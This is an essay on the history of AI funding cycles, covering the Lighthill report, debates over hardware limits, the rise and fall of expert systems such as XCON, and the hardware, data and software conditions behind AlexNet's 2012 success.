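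The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected in the same volume that the research Lighthill condemned had a scientific aim of its own, which was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. McCarthy agreed, and added that AI researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to reduce it. He thought the harder problem was how to represent knowledge of the world inside a program.

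Lighthill also seems to have mistaken the failure of particular methods for the failure of whole subjects. He wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". IBM took up speech recognition in the same decade and eventually succeeded with statistical methods.

Even so, his report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and at the council. Research continued, but Britain did not attempt another major programme until after a meeting in September 1982, which led the government to include AI in its Alvey computing programme.

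### Moravec and McCarthy on raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, made the case that computers were the main problem. He estimated how much computing the human visual system does and compared it with a PDP-10:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what it carries as a million-pixel image.
2. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he guessed that the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to each image.
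3. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 of these operations a second.
4. A PDP-10 would need about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow.

Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of an image. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain and how often they can fire, again gave a factor of about a million. He acknowledged that both estimates depend on rough assumptions, but even a hundredfold error would have left a very large gap.

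He compared AI to early aviation, where flight was extremely difficult with weak engines and much easier with strong ones. He thought "known brute force solutions" already existed for most AI problems, but computers were too slow to run them. Researchers therefore spent their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist.

McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas were enough for human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

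He then used Moravec's own numbers to argue that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it, however slowly. At 160 seconds per operation, applying all 1,000 operations to a picture would take about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer version of the PDP-10 would need only about nine hours.

I find no good answer to this

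 in Moravec's essay, at least for the claim that working methods already existed. Slow computers give correct answers late, and nobody in 1976 could leave a program running over a weekend and come back to a correct description of an ordinary photograph.

But Moravec also argued that fast computers help researchers find methods, because they let researchers try competing schemes and learn from the results. At 44 hours per picture, a researcher with a PDP-10 to himself could run about four trials a week. If it took 10,000 trials to find a good method, he would need about fifty years. McCarthy denied that faster computers were a precondition for AI, but he partly conceded Moravec's point when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in computing power.

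Moravec expected that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy enough computing power to match a human brain, which was far too optimistic. He later wrote that advanced AI and robotics systems had been stuck for decades at about a million instructions per second, or "insect brainpower". That is roughly the speed of the PDP-10. If he was right, AI researchers didn't benefit from much of the improvement in computers during these years, and their slow progress is weak evidence about what they could have achieved with better hardware.

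In *Ripples and puddles*, Moravec granted that it could seem plausible that reasoning programs had enough hardware and lacked ideas. He called the same view "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. His distinction fits the 1970s fairly well. Theorem provers gained little from extra speed, while vision programs struggled to process even one detailed image.

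### Did formal limits make the early methods fragile?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that the leading methods of early AI were vulnerable for mathematical reasons. They describe three kinds of limit:

- **Representation:** the method cannot express the right answer, as with a one-layer perceptron and XOR.
- **Computation:** finding the answer takes too much work, as with a large search tree.
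- **Statistics:** there are too few examples to guarantee that what a program has learned will hold for new cases.

They call a method structurally fragile if at least two of these limits apply at once, given the data and computing power available. They consider fragility necessary but not sufficient for the kind of collapse seen in an AI winter, because money, institutions and engineering also mattered, and they don't claim that the theorems caused the winters. Some of the mathematics also came later. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest presented their proof that training even a three-unit network can be NP-complete, which was too late to have discouraged researchers in 1970.

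The individual limits are real, but the rule that two must apply at once doesn't fit the first wave very well, because the limits on representation and computation applied to different programs. The perceptron was clearly limited by what it could represent. When a suitable set of weights existed, its training procedure found them, and the number of examples it needed grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. Symbolic search was limited mainly by computation.

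The definition may also be too broad. Deep networks are still hard to train in the worst case, and the classical statistical guarantees are still nearly useless for them, so a literal reading of the definition would class today's most successful method as fragile too. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar reply, in effect, that modern networks avoid these limits in practice, but then we cannot predict which methods will stall from the theorems alone.

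### What a faster computer would have changed

If the Science Research Council had bought Edinburgh a computer a thousand times faster than a PDP-10, and researchers had run only existing methods on it, chess programs would have looked two to four steps further ahead. One-layer perceptrons would still have failed at XOR, and translation programs would still have made errors like "maritime piglets". Vision would have gained the most, since Moravec's 44-hour analysis of a picture would have taken less than three minutes.

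Slow computers explain much of the difficulty with vision, but only a small part of the stall in search, translation and one-layer neural networks. This is less certain over ten or twenty years, because researchers with faster computers might have discovered better methods by experiment in that time.

Lighthill singled out DENDRAL as an excellent example of success. The program worked out the possible structures of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. It ran on the computers of the time, and he credited its results to the detailed chemical knowledge its developers had built into it.

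## What started the expert-systems boom, and why did better machines not sustain it?

DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired, became the model for the next boom. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed it in the 1960s with the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. A single chemical formula can fit a huge number of molecular structures, so testing them all would have led to combinatorial explosion. DENDRAL used facts about chemistry to rule most of them out. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) attributed the program's power largely to this knowledge, as Lighthill did.

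Other researchers came to a similar view during the 1970s, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. They moved from looking for powerful general methods of reasoning to looking for better ways to store knowledge. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system has two main parts: a set of rules about one field and an inference engine, a general program that applies them. Mycin, a later system from Feigenbaum's group, used this design to diagnose blood infections. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that showed how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. *Details of the Consultation System* describes a rule for inferring the class of a bacterium from its shape, its response to a laboratory stain and whether it grows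 in oxygen. The rule's certainty factor is 0.8, or "strongly suggestive evidence".

Three invented rules about a car that won't start show how the reasoning works:

1. If the engine doesn't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat (0.8).
2. If the driver left the headlights on overnight, the battery is flat (0.5).
3. If the battery is flat, charging it will get the car started (0.9).

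Like Mycin, the program works backwards from a question, in this case whether to charge the battery. Only rule 3 answers that, so the program must first work out whether the battery is flat. It can do this with rules 1 and 2, but no rule gives the state of the engine or the lights, so the program asks the driver.

Suppose the driver answers yes each time. Mycin's formula for combining two positive factors, a and b, is a + b(1 − a), which gives 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 for a flat battery. The second piece of evidence closes half the remaining gap to certainty. Rule 3 then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in favour of charging.

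Now suppose the driver didn't leave the lights on and the real fault is a corroded cable. The engine still doesn't turn over and the headlights are still dim, so the program recommends charging the battery with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A mechanic would notice the corrosion, but the program has no rule about cables. A faster computer would give the same wrong advice in less time, so somebody has to add a rule about cables and probably change rule 1 as well.

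Feigenbaum used the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of getting such rules out of specialists. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, he adapted it from Donald Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering". A knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the expert.

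Feigenbaum's group also removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept the inference engine, which they called Emycin. It was a shell, a program that could in principle become an expert system for any field once someone added the rules. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. If he was right, a company could copy the skills of its scarcest experts for the cost of software and a series of interviews.

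### XCON

The best evidence that this could pay came from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made the PDP-10 and a newer line of smaller computers, the VAX. Customers could choose from so many options that most orders were unique. Staff had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part went. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the job with conventional software.

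John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that the first version of his program had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write and could handle simple orders. He then showed its output to DEC's specialists and wrote new rules whenever they found a mistake. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports 480 rules extracted in this way, of which 96 determined when to start a part of the job and 384 determined how to extend a partly finished layout. The program was originally called R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

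A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. A blind search would therefore face up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, sequences, and a computer a million times faster could search only about 13 steps further in the same time. For this one task, at least, XCON's rules contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable step every time, so the program avoided this search and never had to go back and try another path.

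In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. But in regular use, between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. About a fifth of the reports came from misunderstandings, but roughly two-fifths pointed to wrong or missing rules. DEC kept improving the program and later said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

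### What the hardware contributed

The method was much older than the boom. A working version of Mycin existed by 1974. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, much of the expert-system research of the 1970s ran on the PDP-10 and its successor. Moravec thought the PDP-10 was at least 100,000 times too slow for human-like vision, but it was fast enough to apply a few hundred rules.

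XCON, the most celebrated expert system of the boom, also began on a PDP-10. Each step took about 0.15 seconds, so an order of 1,000 steps took about two and a half minutes. This rose to five minutes as orders became more complex and the program gained new features. In August 1980 DEC moved XCON to a VAX, which was cheaper but slower, and the time tripled to 15 minutes. XCON went into wider use on this slower computer. McDermott expected new software for running the rules to make it ten times faster on the same VAX, cutting the time to about a minute and a half.

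Cheaper computers probably did more for the boom than faster ones, since a company that could never have justified a PDP-10 might buy a smaller machine. Most American AI researchers wrote in Lisp, a language designed for handling symbols, which ran inefficiently on ordinary processors, so two companies founded by people from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own versions. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that these Lisp machines often came with sophisticated programming tools. The tools must have been valuable to people who spent their days changing rules and testing the results.

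Proof that expert systems could save money and fear of Japanese competition seem to explain the timing of the boom better than the method or the machines do. Polit dates the surge of publicity to about 1982, when XCON was already a commercial success and Japan had just made AI the focus of a national computing project.

### Public programmes that bet on hardware

In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with many processors working at once, designed to run programs based on logic. The project also aimed to let people communicate with computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. The same fears led Britain to start the Alvey programme and European governments to start a joint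 programme called ESPRIT.

The American response came closest to a direct test of the hardware explanation. In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. It therefore funded research on parallel supercomputers and microelectronics, and planned to combine the results in military systems such as a self-driving vehicle.

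Speech recognition progressed well, but much of the rest disappointed, and DARPA gave up on the vehicle after four years. Haigh says budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed to the retreat.

Someone who thinks AI progress depends on hardware could fairly object that the computers never became good enough. A self-driving vehicle must see the road, and Moravec's estimates put vision far beyond the machines of the 1970s. If computing power per dollar grew a thousandfold every twenty years, it grew only about fourfold between 1983 and 1987. DARPA hoped that parallel computers would beat that trend, but four years was little time to close so large a gap. The vehicle's failure shows that DARPA was wrong about how soon better computers would be enough, but it doesn't show whether much better ones would have been. Expert systems are a clearer test of whether hardware was the limit, because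 their rules already ran on the computers that companies had.

### Why the industry collapsed

Better hardware destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to engineers and scientists of every kind, so they had far more customers than the makers of Lisp machines. According to Senator, the specialised machines could not keep up. By 1987 a customer could run Lisp on an ordinary workstation for much less money.

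The companies that sold expert-system software also struggled, even though their customers no longer needed special computers and shells soon ran on personal computers. Senator explains that most of the cost lay in collecting and writing down the knowledge, not in the inference engine. Customers wanted a system that already knew about their business, but an empty shell left them to do the hardest work themselves.

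Expert systems also needed continual work after they were built. Polit thought that maintenance was probably their largest cost, since a system that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. The DEC engineers who took over XCON needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage it. The program grew from about 750 rules in 1979 to 6,200 in 1986. By then DEC's staff were changing about half of the rules every year, or roughly twelve each working day.

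By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. At an assumed $100,000 per person a year, they would have cost about $6 million, far less than the savings DEC reported. XCON may well have remained a good investment for DEC, which had a large, expensive problem that suited rules unusually well. Other businesses that bought expert systems to reduce their need for experts found that they had to hire AI specialists to maintain them. Few could support a team as large as DEC's, and a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

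Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, as with the corroded cable. They could not learn from their mistakes. Even a system that worked could be less useful than it looked, because it often automated only a small part of someone's job. Senator's example is medicine, where diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time.

### The warning of 1984

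Some researchers had seen trouble coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the 1984 conference panel that made the phrase "AI winter" popular. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who created XCON) opened the panel by describing a worst case for the next five years. He didn't think it very likely, but much of it came true.

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
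|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail. | DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money elsewhere. |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and Japan's government leaves computing at once. | The project had little commercial success, but the government kept funding it into the 1990s. |
| Every startup fails. | The industry shrank sharply. Some firms lasted for years, such as Carnegie Group, which a British company bought in 1998. |
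| Large companies lose interest. | Texas Instruments and Xerox stopped selling Lisp machines. |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. | Grants became scarcer, but funders still supported particular applications, such as image understanding. |

The panel disagreed about what might cause a collapse. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about large companies whose new AI groups consisted of people who had read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, who would then complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. John McDermott replied that customers with inflated hopes would become better informed and not withdraw their support. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among the makers of AI computers and expert systems but thought that government funding would hold up.

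Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about his own agency. Schank was largely right about the corporate AI groups, since Haigh blames the collapse of the software market mainly on customers who couldn't build the necessary skills in-house. It is less clear that executives' complaints had much influence on DARPA's decision.

XCON still provided most of the evidence for the expert-systems boom when the boom was already well under way. When an audience member asked for examples of other successful expert systems, John McDermott named several but admitted that he didn't know how much money they saved.

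Balakrishnan Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that "all it takes is more architecture, faster systems". He thought researchers had only weak theories of knowledge and even weaker theories of how to use it, and that running 30,000 rules would not change that.

### Precondition or sufficient cause?

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, went on sale at about the same time as expert systems. They too came out of university and corporate laboratories, and startups with close ties to universities sold them to much the same kind of customer. Database companies such as Oracle thrived. Haigh makes this comparison to show how hard expert systems were to use, but it also bears on hardware. Both industries had access to the same computers, so a general shortage of computing power can't explain why only one of them collapsed.

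Doug Lenat's Cyc project tested whether more rules and better computers would cure the brittleness of expert systems. The project set out to write down everyday knowledge. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. An American industrial consortium created to counter Japan paid for the work, and a private company took it over in the 1990s. Cyc now has about 30 million rules, but Lenat's original vision never materialised, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. Computers improved throughout the project's four decades, so its history is strong evidence that better hardware was not enough for this approach, though it is only one project and another team might have organised the knowledge differently.

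None of this contradicts the common explanation of AI's pauses, which covers what has to happen before a pause can end, not whether progress will continue once computers improve. The explanation also fits the start of this boom if stored specialist knowledge counts as the new method. But expert systems didn't need faster computers, since the important early ones ran on machines of the 1970s. An industry may have needed cheaper computers to develop, because few companies could have bought a PDP-10 to try the idea out.

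The industry lacked a cheaper way to obtain knowledge and keep it up to date. From the late 1980s, researchers increasingly turned to machine learning, hoping that programs could extract knowledge from data without a knowledge engineer having to write every rule.

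## Why did deep learning have to wait until about 2012?

Researchers had most of the methods for training deep neural networks, a form of machine learning, by about 1990. By the mid-1990s, American banks were using a neural network to read cheques. Yet neural networks seemed a backwater in 2008, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The boom started only after AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

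The usual explanation is that computers were too slow. The people involved mostly agree, but they also blame a shortage of labelled pictures and some poor choices in how they set up their networks.

### When the ideas appeared

American perceptron researchers of the 1960s had no good way to train a network with several layers, but researchers elsewhere did. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits the first working method to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who published it in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. They trained each layer before adding the next. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In Japan, Shun-Ichi Amari proposed in 1967 training all the layers together through many small corrections, and he and a student tried this on a small network.

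Backpropagation has several inventors. Henry Kelley published a precursor in 1960 for problems in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1982. The method became popular after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, which showed that the hidden layers of a network trained this way learn useful features by themselves.

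Cheaper computers may have helped the 1986 paper catch on. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and desktop computers had just reached the wealthier university laboratories. Someone who read about backpropagation in 1986 could try it out, which would have been much harder in 1970.

AlexNet was also a convolutional network, a type that suits images. An ordinary layer has a separate weight for every connection between a pixel and a unit. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, at every position in the image. If the grid learns to detect a vertical edge, it can detect one anywhere. This greatly reduces the number of parameters, but the computer still has to do the multiplications at every position.

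By Schmidhuber's dates, the main parts of AlexNet had all existed in some form for more than twenty years:

| Part of AlexNet | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Units that replace negative totals with zero | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1969 |
| Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970 |
| Convolutional layers | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1979 |
| Max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small area | Yamaguchi and colleagues, 1990 |
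| Random disruption during training, later known as dropout | Stephen Hanson, 1990 |

Schmidhuber gives generous credit to early versions of ideas, including his own team's, and an early version may lack something that made the later one work. But even a stricter historian would have trouble finding a major idea in AlexNet that was new in 2012.

### The digit reader of 1989

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, joined Bell Labs in 1988. In 1989 he and his colleagues published a convolutional network that read handwritten digits from American postal codes. Karpathy, an AI researcher who re-created the network in 2022, believes it was the first real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

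The network had 9,760 parameters. Training it on 7,291 16-by-16-pixel images, with 23 passes through the whole set, took three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or about 5%.

To process one image, the network did about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. Training triples the arithmetic, so the whole run took:

64,000 × 2 × 3 × (7,291 × 23) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

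Spread over three days, this is about 250,000 operations a second. The rule of thumb based on parameter count would give only about 10 billion FLOP, because it assumes that the network uses each parameter once per image. This network used each one between six and seven times on average.

Backpropagation was essential even for a network this small. Without it, the obvious way to find out how a parameter affects the error is to change that parameter slightly and run the network again. With 9,760 parameters, that takes 9,761 runs for every image. Backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs. Without backpropagation, the three days of training would have taken nearly 27 years.

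LeCun's networks sold well. By the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques, and at one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. A version that LeCun and his colleagues described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. Deep learning was therefore useful well before 2012, but harder tasks had to wait, because LeCun and others got poor results with larger and more complicated images.

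In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) wrote that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced neural network research. According to *[Read Paper] Deep Learning Hardware* (2020), a summary of that paper, he gave four reasons why neural networks lost favour in the mid-1990s: computers were slow, few applications justified the cost of collecting a large labelled dataset, flexible neural network software took a lot of work to write, and many institutions were reluctant to share theirs. Popular accounts rarely mention the software problem, but it meant that a newcomer might have to spend months programming before training anything.

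### Why ordinary processors were bad at the job

Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so it does a million multiplications for each example. The layer computes the product Wx, where W is the matrix of weights, with one row for each unit, and x is the column of inputs. For a batch of 100 examples, the inputs form a matrix X with 100 columns, and the layer computes WX, which takes 100 million multiplications.

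Training requires two more products of about the same size, one to calculate the corrections to the weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing an answer.

The 100 million multiplications don't depend on each other, so a thousand small processors could split them. An ordinary processor of the 1980s did them more or less one after another. It also had to fetch the numbers from memory through a single channel. In a layer like this one, if the network handles one example at a time, the processor uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication, so it can easily spend more time waiting for numbers than multiplying them.

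*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware, with neural networks as a leading example. It says the memory bottleneck made it impossible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. That is too strong, since LeCun trained his multilayer networks on a workstation. One of Hooker's own examples suggests that the main obstacle was cost. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

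### The neural chips of the 1990s

Engineers understood the problem early and built special hardware for neural networks. Reetuparna Das, writing for SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group, lists more than a dozen such chips and machines from the late 1980s and 1990s. Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments all made one.

Some of these designs look quite modern. MANTRA I, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, had up to 1,600 simple processors arranged in a grid to do matrix operations, and today's AI chips often use similar grids. CNAPS, from the American company Adaptive Solutions, used chips with 64 processing elements that all carried out the same instruction at once.

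None of them became a lasting commercial success. *XDANNG* (2009), a paper on spreading neural networks across many computers, attributes this to competition from general-purpose machines, which were more flexible and improved quickly. Schmidhuber estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, suppose a company starts designing a neural chip that would be ten times faster than today's ordinary processors at the same price. If development takes three years, ordinary processors will be about four times faster by the time the chip goes on sale, so its lead will have shrunk to two and a half times, and after another two years it will have no lead at all.

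*Wireless Sensor Networks as Parallel and Distributed Hardware Platform* (2025) adds that most neural chips were too small for large networks and tied to one training algorithm. The paper promotes a rival kind of hardware, so its criticism may be too harsh. Still, a chip that suits only one algorithm is a poor purchase when researchers keep changing algorithms.

Hooker thinks the lack of a consumer market was decisive. A new chip now costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, and only large sales can repay that. There were too few neural network researchers to support a chip of their own. She also notes that much of the parallel hardware that governments and companies paid for in the 1980s, including Japan's Fifth Generation machines, favoured logic programs and was poorly suited to neural networks.

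### How researchers took over graphics chips

Neural chips had lacked a market, but GPUs had one because gamers wanted better graphics. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) estimates that GPUs can speed up training by a factor of 50 or more, and credits video games with lowering GPU prices.

Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a shallow neural network on a GPU in 2004, and Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues used one in 2006 to train a convolutional network for processing documents. At that time, researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In late 2006 the GPU maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers write other kinds of programs for its chips.

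Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped CUDA would attract customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, but few people wanted it at first. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, although the financial crisis hurt most companies that year. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network for speech recognition, and the results surprised him. He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

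In 2010 Dan Ciresan, working with Schmidhuber in Switzerland, used a GPU and plain backpropagation to train a deep network that set a new record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The following year Ciresan and his colleagues trained DanNet, a much faster and deeper convolutional network that won several image-recognition contests.

The use of GPUs for neural networks was partly luck. Demand for better-looking games paid for most of the hardware, and Nvidia had other scientific uses in mind when it made the chips usable for more than graphics. If video games had stayed two-dimensional, researchers might have had to wait much longer for cheap parallel chips.

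### What AlexNet did

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet for the 2012 ImageNet contest, which involved labelling photographs with one of 1,000 categories. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeCun's network of 1998. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the full set about 90 times. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars each.

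The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong on 15.3% of the test photographs, while the next-best entry was wrong on 26.2%. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had used support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible gap. The 2011 winner had barely improved on the 2010 result, and AlexNet improved on the 2011 result by about ten percentage points.

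Krizhevsky presented the result at a conference in Florence that October. LeCun, who was in the audience, called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Apart from its size, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. Within months Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and the two students.

### The same training run on older computers

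OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. One counts the arithmetic. Each photograph took about 750 million multiplications, so the sum has the same form as for the digit reader:

(1.2 million photographs × 90 passes) × 750 million × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other starts from the hardware. Each card could do up to 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumes that training achieved a third of that speed:

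2 cards × 1.58 trillion × 0.33 × 5.5 days ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two estimates agree closely, though OpenAI warns that such figures can be wrong by a factor of two or three. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly eight million times as much arithmetic as training the digit reader. LeCun's workstation, at 250,000 operations a second, would have taken about 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

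ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, could have trained AlexNet in about five and a half days, almost exactly as long as the two gaming cards took. Intel built the machine for the US Department of Energy. The estimate assumes it would have run at its speed on TOP500's standard test, which *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* records as 1.068 trillion operations a second. The test solves a huge set of equations, which relies heavily on matrix multiplication, so it is a fair guide to how fast the machine could multiply matrices.

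The machine also had enough memory to hold all 1.2 million photographs. Mattson and Henry report 594 gigabytes in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*. The photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, take up about 236 gigabytes uncompressed.

In practice, training would have been slower. AlexNet updated its weights after every 128 photographs, but ASCI Red had more than 4,500 nodes, so researchers would have had to split each photograph's calculations across many nodes. Each node had its own memory, so the nodes would have spent much of their time exchanging results. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors reach about a sixth of their theoretical speed when they train networks. If ASCI Red had run at a sixth of its test speed, training would have taken about a month.

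A large enough computer, ASCI Red, existed fifteen years before AlexNet, but neural network researchers could not use it. It filled 104 cabinets and about 2,500 square feet, cost tens of millions of dollars, and was built for defence work such as simulating nuclear weapons. Neural networks had also gone out of fashion, so a group working on them would not have been given a month of its time.

Researchers also need more than one run. They have to choose the number of layers, the size of each layer and how strongly to correct the weights, and they usually find good values by trying many combinations. Krizhevsky could start a new experiment every week on equipment a student could own. In 1997, fifty experiments of that size would have taken the world's fastest computer most of a year, even at full speed.

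So AlexNet came close to requiring cheap computing, rather than fast computing at any price. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, reaching roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At that rate, it would have reached AlexNet's level only around 2030. From 2010 it doubled about every six months. Cheaper parallel chips such as GPUs made this possible, but researchers also became willing to spend much more on a single run once they saw that larger networks worked.

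### The missing photographs

Nobody in 1997 had 1.2 million labelled photographs to feed into a supercomputer. Even ten years later, most computer vision researchers worked with far smaller collections. One of the leading ones, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images in 101 categories. Fei-Fei Li built it as a doctoral student and checked the images herself over a few months.

In 2007, as a new professor at Princeton, Li decided to collect pictures of almost every kind of object people commonly come across. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a large database of English words, and searched the web for pictures of each. People then had to check that each picture matched its category. Li had planned to hire undergraduates to do this, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that it would take more than 18 years.

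Li's team switched to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier that lets people anywhere do small tasks for small payments. This cut the time to two years. The team named the finished collection ImageNet and released it in 2009. It had 14 million pictures, and three people looked at each one. The contest used a smaller version with 1,000 categories.

It is hard to say whether a rich laboratory could have made the contest version in 1997. Having three people spend ten seconds each on every training photograph would have taken 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Checking rejected pictures would have taken more time, but a large laboratory could have paid for it. Finding the photographs would probably have been harder. Li relied on Google's image search, which started in 2001, and on the digital pictures that people had already uploaded.

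Researchers would also have needed a reason to try. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said later. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and a conference accepted her paper in 2009 only for a poster session. This scepticism was reasonable, because the methods of the time gained little from so many pictures. Eleven teams entered the 2010 contest, and the winner was only slightly better than existing systems.

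The contests of 2010 and 2011 also show that ImageNet alone was not enough. Anyone could use the pictures for those two years, but results hardly improved until a team used them to train a large neural network, AlexNet, on GPUs. AlexNet also needed a dataset that large. With only the 9,000 pictures of Caltech 101, it would have had more than 6,000 parameters per picture and could simply have memorised the pictures.

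### Vanishing gradients and how researchers dealt with them

Before the 1990s, researchers usually got poor results when they added more layers. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis. As backpropagation works back from the output, it multiplies the error signal at each layer by two numbers: the weight of the connection and the slope of the unit's activation function. The activation function is the adjustment that a unit makes to its total before passing it on, and its slope measures how much the output changes when the total changes slightly. In a simple chain with one unit in each layer, the signal that reaches the first layer is:

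error at the output × (weight × slope) × (weight × slope) × …

with one bracket for every layer that the signal passes through.

Many early networks used the sigmoid, a smooth curve that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so if the weights are about 1, the signal shrinks to at most a quarter of its size at every layer. It is at most about a thousandth of its original size after five layers and a millionth after ten. The layers near the input then hardly learn anything, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Large weights can cause the opposite problem. If each layer doubles the signal, it grows to about a thousand times its original size after ten layers, and the corrections swing wildly.

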